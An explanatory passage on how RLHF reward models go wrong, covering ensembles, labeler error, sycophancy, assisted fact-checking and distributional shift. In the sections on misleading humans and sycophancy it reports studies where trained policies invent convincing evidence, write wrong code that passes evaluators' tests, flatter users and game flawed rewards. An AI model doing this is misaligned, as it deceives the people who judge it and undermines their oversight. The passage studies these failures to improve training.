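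An ensemble can be more selective than a KL penalty. The developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, usually from different random starting points, and scores each response with all of them. The developer then takes a pessimistic score, which is either the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. This lowers the scores of responses the models disagree about and leaves the scores of familiar responses roughly unchanged.

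Suppose five reward models score the overrated responses in the three-kinds example at 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, and agree about the other kinds. At $\beta=0.5$, training the policy on only the model that scores them at 3 produces a mean true reward of 0.161. Training on the average score raises this to 0.442, and training on the lowest score raises it to 0.448. But if all five models score them at 3, combining the scores makes no difference. Like Anthropic's check of one reward model against another, this method misses errors that the models share.

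Ackermann and colleagues cite several earlier papers in which ensembles produced better policies. In the title of one, Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors write that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a reward model's errors. The ensembles in Wolf and colleagues' simulation learned from fresh labels in each round, so their good results with larger reward models don't show how well an ensemble works when every label is old.

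Pessimism can also keep the policy away from rare responses that people would like very much. Human comparisons of a few such responses would show whether people do like them. A developer could use reward heads like those of Asghari and colleagues to lower uncertain scores between batches of human labels, and then to choose which responses people compare next.

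## Which errors remain when the reward model is retrained continually?

New comparisons correct a reward model's error only if the policy produces responses that reveal the error and people judge those responses correctly. The calculations with three kinds of response assumed that both conditions hold. If people make the same mistake as the reward model, more comparisons only reinforce it.

Suppose the overrated responses, whose true reward is −1, also impress the labelers, who judge them as if they were worth 2. A few hundred comparisons of the current policy's responses will bring the reward model's score close to 2, and thousands more will bring it closer still. Policies trained against this fully retrained reward model come out as follows:

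| $\beta$ | Overrated responses | Mean reward as labelers judge it | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 0.499 | 0.401 |
| 0.25 | 32% | 1.224 | 0.261 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 1.996 | −0.991 |

The labelers rate the policy more and more highly, while its true quality peaks and then falls far below the starting point. Checking the reward model against the same labelers would not reveal this decline, because its scores match their judgments.

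Comparisons can also mislead when labelers overlook something. In an example from Casper and colleagues, labelers always recognise that type A responses are worth 1. They correctly value type B responses at 10 in 40% of cases and dismiss them as worthless in the rest. Labelers therefore prefer A 60% of the time, and the reward model scores A 0.41 higher. Yet B is worth 4 on average, even if it really is worthless whenever they dismiss it.

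### Wrong answers that persuade people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a policy's mistakes harder to spot. In one task, a policy built from Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the team could check people's verdicts against them.

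For the questions, the team trained one reward model on human judgements of such arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, it had too few human judgements to train one, so it rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

The team then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers in three minutes each, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs in ten. They earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which policy had written what they were judging. PPO barely improved correctness, but it changed the verdicts:

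| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than a coin flip. If labelers compared such answers equally badly, the next round of comparisons would on average teach the reward model the wrong order. Collecting several labels per answer wouldn't help, because if each person independently approves a wrong answer 70.2% of the time, a majority of three approves it 79% of the time.

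Evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, but not because they tried less. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the later programs. The trained policy's invented evidence was more convincing, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. Its incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One program that passed all the evaluators' tests passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier policy's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

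When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the policy became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not PPO, was the cause. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the network's internal activations. A similar method had detected a deliberately sabotaged model's flawed programs almost perfectly, but theirs did little better than chance.

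The experiment stopped after one round, so it shows how bad the next round's labels might be but not what retraining on them would do. It also used small models and short time limits. More time may not be enough for labelers to catch the errors, though. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval can rise while honesty falls. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to over 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

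### How a slight bias towards agreement grows

People can also favour a response because it agrees with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this bias assuming unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any scores, so missing data can't be the cause.

They take prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct them. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the average reward gap between the two groups is

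$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right]$$

where $y_1$ is an agreeing response, $y_0$ is a correcting one, and $P$ is the share of people who prefer the first. If 62% of people prefer the agreeing response in every such pair, the gap is 0.5. Training at KL coefficient $\beta$ then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5/\beta}$. A policy that starts out agreeing 20% of the time will do so 40% of the time at $\beta=0.5$ and 97% of the time at $\beta=0.1$.

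Because the formula averages log odds, a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If 60% of people prefer the agreeing response in nine of ten pairs but only 1% prefer it in the tenth, the gap is about −0.1 and light optimisation makes the policy agree less. Labelers who almost always reject the worst flattery can offset a mild bias towards agreement in other pairs.

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 responses to each prompt that agreed with the false belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-N sampling chose agreeing responses more often as N grew. On the other prompts, it chose them less often.

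Their proposed remedy subtracts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of agreeing responses to these prompts. The smallest penalty that prevents agreement from increasing is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the starting policy's agreeing and correcting responses. In the example above, this gives 0.5 and cancels the bias exactly. Shapira and colleagues haven't trained a policy this way, although they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's errors just as it exploits the reward model's. It might, for example, endorse a belief by choosing which facts to mention.

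They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the responses, because that person may share the false belief. If so, the comparisons that users of a deployed model supply so quickly would also be more biased. But using independent labelers wouldn't remove every shared bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that labelers who work under the same conditions may err in the same direction, in which case checking whether they agree won't expose the error.

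### Do assisted labelers do better?

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a 2025 Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant helps people check facts. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users, which more careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

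On its own, the AI assistant was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a human majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the human majority. Using human votes for those sentences and the assistant's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

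The team then varied what people saw when they judged the difficult sentences. Search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it where the verdict was wrong. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they reached 84–86% where the verdict was right but did worse than unassisted people where it was wrong. Those gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so accuracy improved overall only when people saw the evidence alone.

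When people voted on the difficult sentences with the evidence shown to them, accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3%. Part of this gain may come from practice, because people from the earlier tests could take part again. In a later test, more practised people brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% without assistance. Showing these people the evidence did not measurably help, and adding the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

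So assistance can improve labels, but the right kind depends on the labelers' skill, and a developer would have to keep testing it. The experiment also didn't involve optimisation. Nobody had trained Gemini to persuade these particular people, and Jain and colleagues didn't train a policy on the improved labels. The missing test would repeat the work of Wen and colleagues over several rounds, with assisted labelers in one condition and unassisted labelers in the other.

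### How the policy shapes its own training data

Even accurate labelers can judge only the responses they see, and the reward model influences those through the policy it trains. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. They distinguish two forms:

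- **Covariate shift** changes which inputs appear. In RLHF, the policy starts to write different responses.
- **Concept shift** changes the right answer for a given input. Users might grow used to a policy's style, for example, and come to prefer it.

New comparisons can correct the reward model after a covariate shift, but after a concept shift they reflect people's changed preferences, including any that the policy caused and people would not have wanted to acquire.

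Krueger and colleagues were mainly concerned that an algorithm could learn to cause such shifts because they raise its score. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers with a mean of zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if its second prediction exceeds 0.5, the first number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. The learner can therefore reduce its future error by adding about 0.25 to its squared error now.

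Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent didn't learn to change their environment for later benefit, because this training only reduced the error at the current step. They often did learn to when an outer loop trained several learners and repeatedly replaced the worst with copies of the best. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift faster and further. The proposed remedy rotates learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefits from changes it made earlier. This worked in simple tests but not in the recommender.

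PPO with a fixed reward model resembles the ordinary learner, since the policy gains nothing during training from influencing the next round's comparisons. But a developer who releases several versions and builds on the ones users rate highest adds a kind of outer loop. Krueger and colleagues didn't study language models, so it is an open question whether this selection favours policies that change users' preferences.

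### When the policy stops writing what it underrates

The covariate shift makes overestimated rewards easier to detect and underestimated ones harder. Casper and colleagues observe that features with overestimated rewards become more common in the comparisons, while features with underestimated rewards disappear. In one case, training raised the number of pairs that were informative about an overestimated reward from about 2 to 318 in 1,000.

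Suppose 0.2% of the reference policy's responses are unusually good, with a true reward of 1, but the reward model scores them at −1 and everything else correctly at 0. In 1,000 comparisons from the reference policy, about 4 include exactly one of these responses, too few to prevent such an error reliably. After training at $\beta=0.25$, only about 1 in 27,000 of the policy's responses is of this kind. The next 1,000 comparisons include 0.07 of them on average, so further rounds of retraining leave the error in place. A developer would need about 14,000 comparisons to expect one.

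Reinforcement learning generally makes the policy's outputs less varied, which also removes alternatives that the reward model scored correctly. This is sometimes desirable. Casper and colleagues note that a model that is 90% sure the answer is "yes" should always say "probably", rather than "yes" nine times and "no" once. But the lost variety matters for the reward model's training data even when users don't miss it.

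Choosing the most uncertain pair among the policy's samples can't recover a response that the policy no longer samples, but a developer can take some of the compared responses from other policies, as Nie and colleagues did. They also removed near-duplicate prompts and capped each character at 3% of the conversations. To stop the reward model from learning superficial features, they filtered out pairs by differences in length and emoji count, and asked labelers to mark responses that repeated a stock pattern. Their engagement gains came from the whole process, so the gains don't show how much these measures contributed.

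The drawback of such a mix is that comparisons of other policies' responses provide less information about the current policy's mistakes. Including a small share of responses from the supervised policy may be a reasonable compromise, but no experiment described here shows how large that share should be.

### Can the reward model train a new policy?

A reward model that is retrained alongside a policy may become reliable only for that policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this in three steps:

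1. Train a reward model and a policy together, collecting new comparisons as the policy improves.
2. Freeze the reward model and use it to train a second policy from random weights.
3. Score both policies with the true reward.

Their main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. All preference labels came from the true reward, and every run used 2,000 comparisons. Only the amount of policy training between batches varied, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each setting, the team trained ten reward models and used each to train five new policies.

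More training made the original policies better and the new ones worse. With 1 million steps, the comparisons covered movements of all qualities, but with 8 million, nearly all of them showed good running. The team hypothesizes that the reward model from the longer training could rank good runs but had learned little about how to score a beginner's clumsy movements. Earlier versions of the reward model had guided the original policy through that stage, so its performance did not reveal the problem.

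*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a related failure. A reward function learned from one policy's behaviour matched the true reward on that behaviour by relying on the wrong feature. In a changed environment, it would have rewarded moving to an object that destroys the goal.

McKinney and colleagues also tried averaging five reward models. In a grid world with two rooms, where the original policy mostly stayed in one, a single reward model sometimes gave spuriously high scores to the other room, and some new policies earned almost no reward. With the average of five, every new policy did at least as well as the original. They report this result only for the grid world, so averaging may not prevent the failure in HalfCheetah. In a simpler grid, extra policy training caused no such failure.

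These results matter for anyone who restarts the policy in each round. The restarted policy writes like the supervised policy again, while the newest comparisons contain responses from a much more optimised one. The mismatch is milder than in HalfCheetah because a supervised policy already writes sensible text. In the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, restarted policies improved even when the reward model was trained on only the newest comparisons, though the simulation used tiny models and four rounds. Keeping the first round's comparisons in the training data is an easy precaution.

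A developer could also run the test itself every few rounds, by training a new policy from the supervised one and having people judge it against the policy trained alongside the reward model. This requires an extra run of reinforcement learning and can't detect errors that the judges share.

### Forgetting earlier comparisons

Discarding old comparisons can bring back a corrected error, as in the earlier example with three kinds of response. This can happen even if the developer keeps training the same reward model instead of starting again each round, because new updates can overwrite what the model learned from older comparisons.

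For a reward model with fixed hidden states $h$, an update on a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$ changes the gap between an overrated response $y_o$ and an ordinary one $y_n$ by

$$\eta\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big[h(y_o)-h(y_n)\big]\cdot\big[h(y_c)-h(y_r)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\Delta$ is now the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the policy has stopped writing overrated responses, and labelers now compare correct answers and prefer the more confidently worded ones. Overrated responses are confident too, so the dot product is positive, say 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and an average factor of 0.5, each update raises the gap by 0.01, and 400 updates take it from the correct −1 back to 3. None of the new comparisons opposes this, because none contains an overrated response.

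Mixing in old comparisons counteracts this drift. The two responses in an old pair differ directly in the relevant way, so the dot product is larger, say 4. Once the gap has drifted up to 0, replaying such a pair lowers it by about 0.09 on average, which cancels nine of the new updates. If one pair in ten were old, the reward model would not come to prefer the overrated response, but the gap would still rise from −1.

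The evidence for mixing older pairs with new ones is indirect, because the advantage of pooling them in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues may have come mostly from the extra data. A direct test would be to train one reward model on the newest pairs and another on an equal number of pairs drawn from old and new rounds, then evaluate both on held-out pairs from earlier rounds.

If comparisons from all rounds are pooled, the time needed to train the reward model grows in proportion to the number of rounds so far. Pooling also keeps old labels that may no longer be right, for instance because the labeling guidelines or what users want has changed. A developer who suspects this can have people judge a sample of the old pairs again, then drop or relabel the kinds of pairs that they now judge differently.
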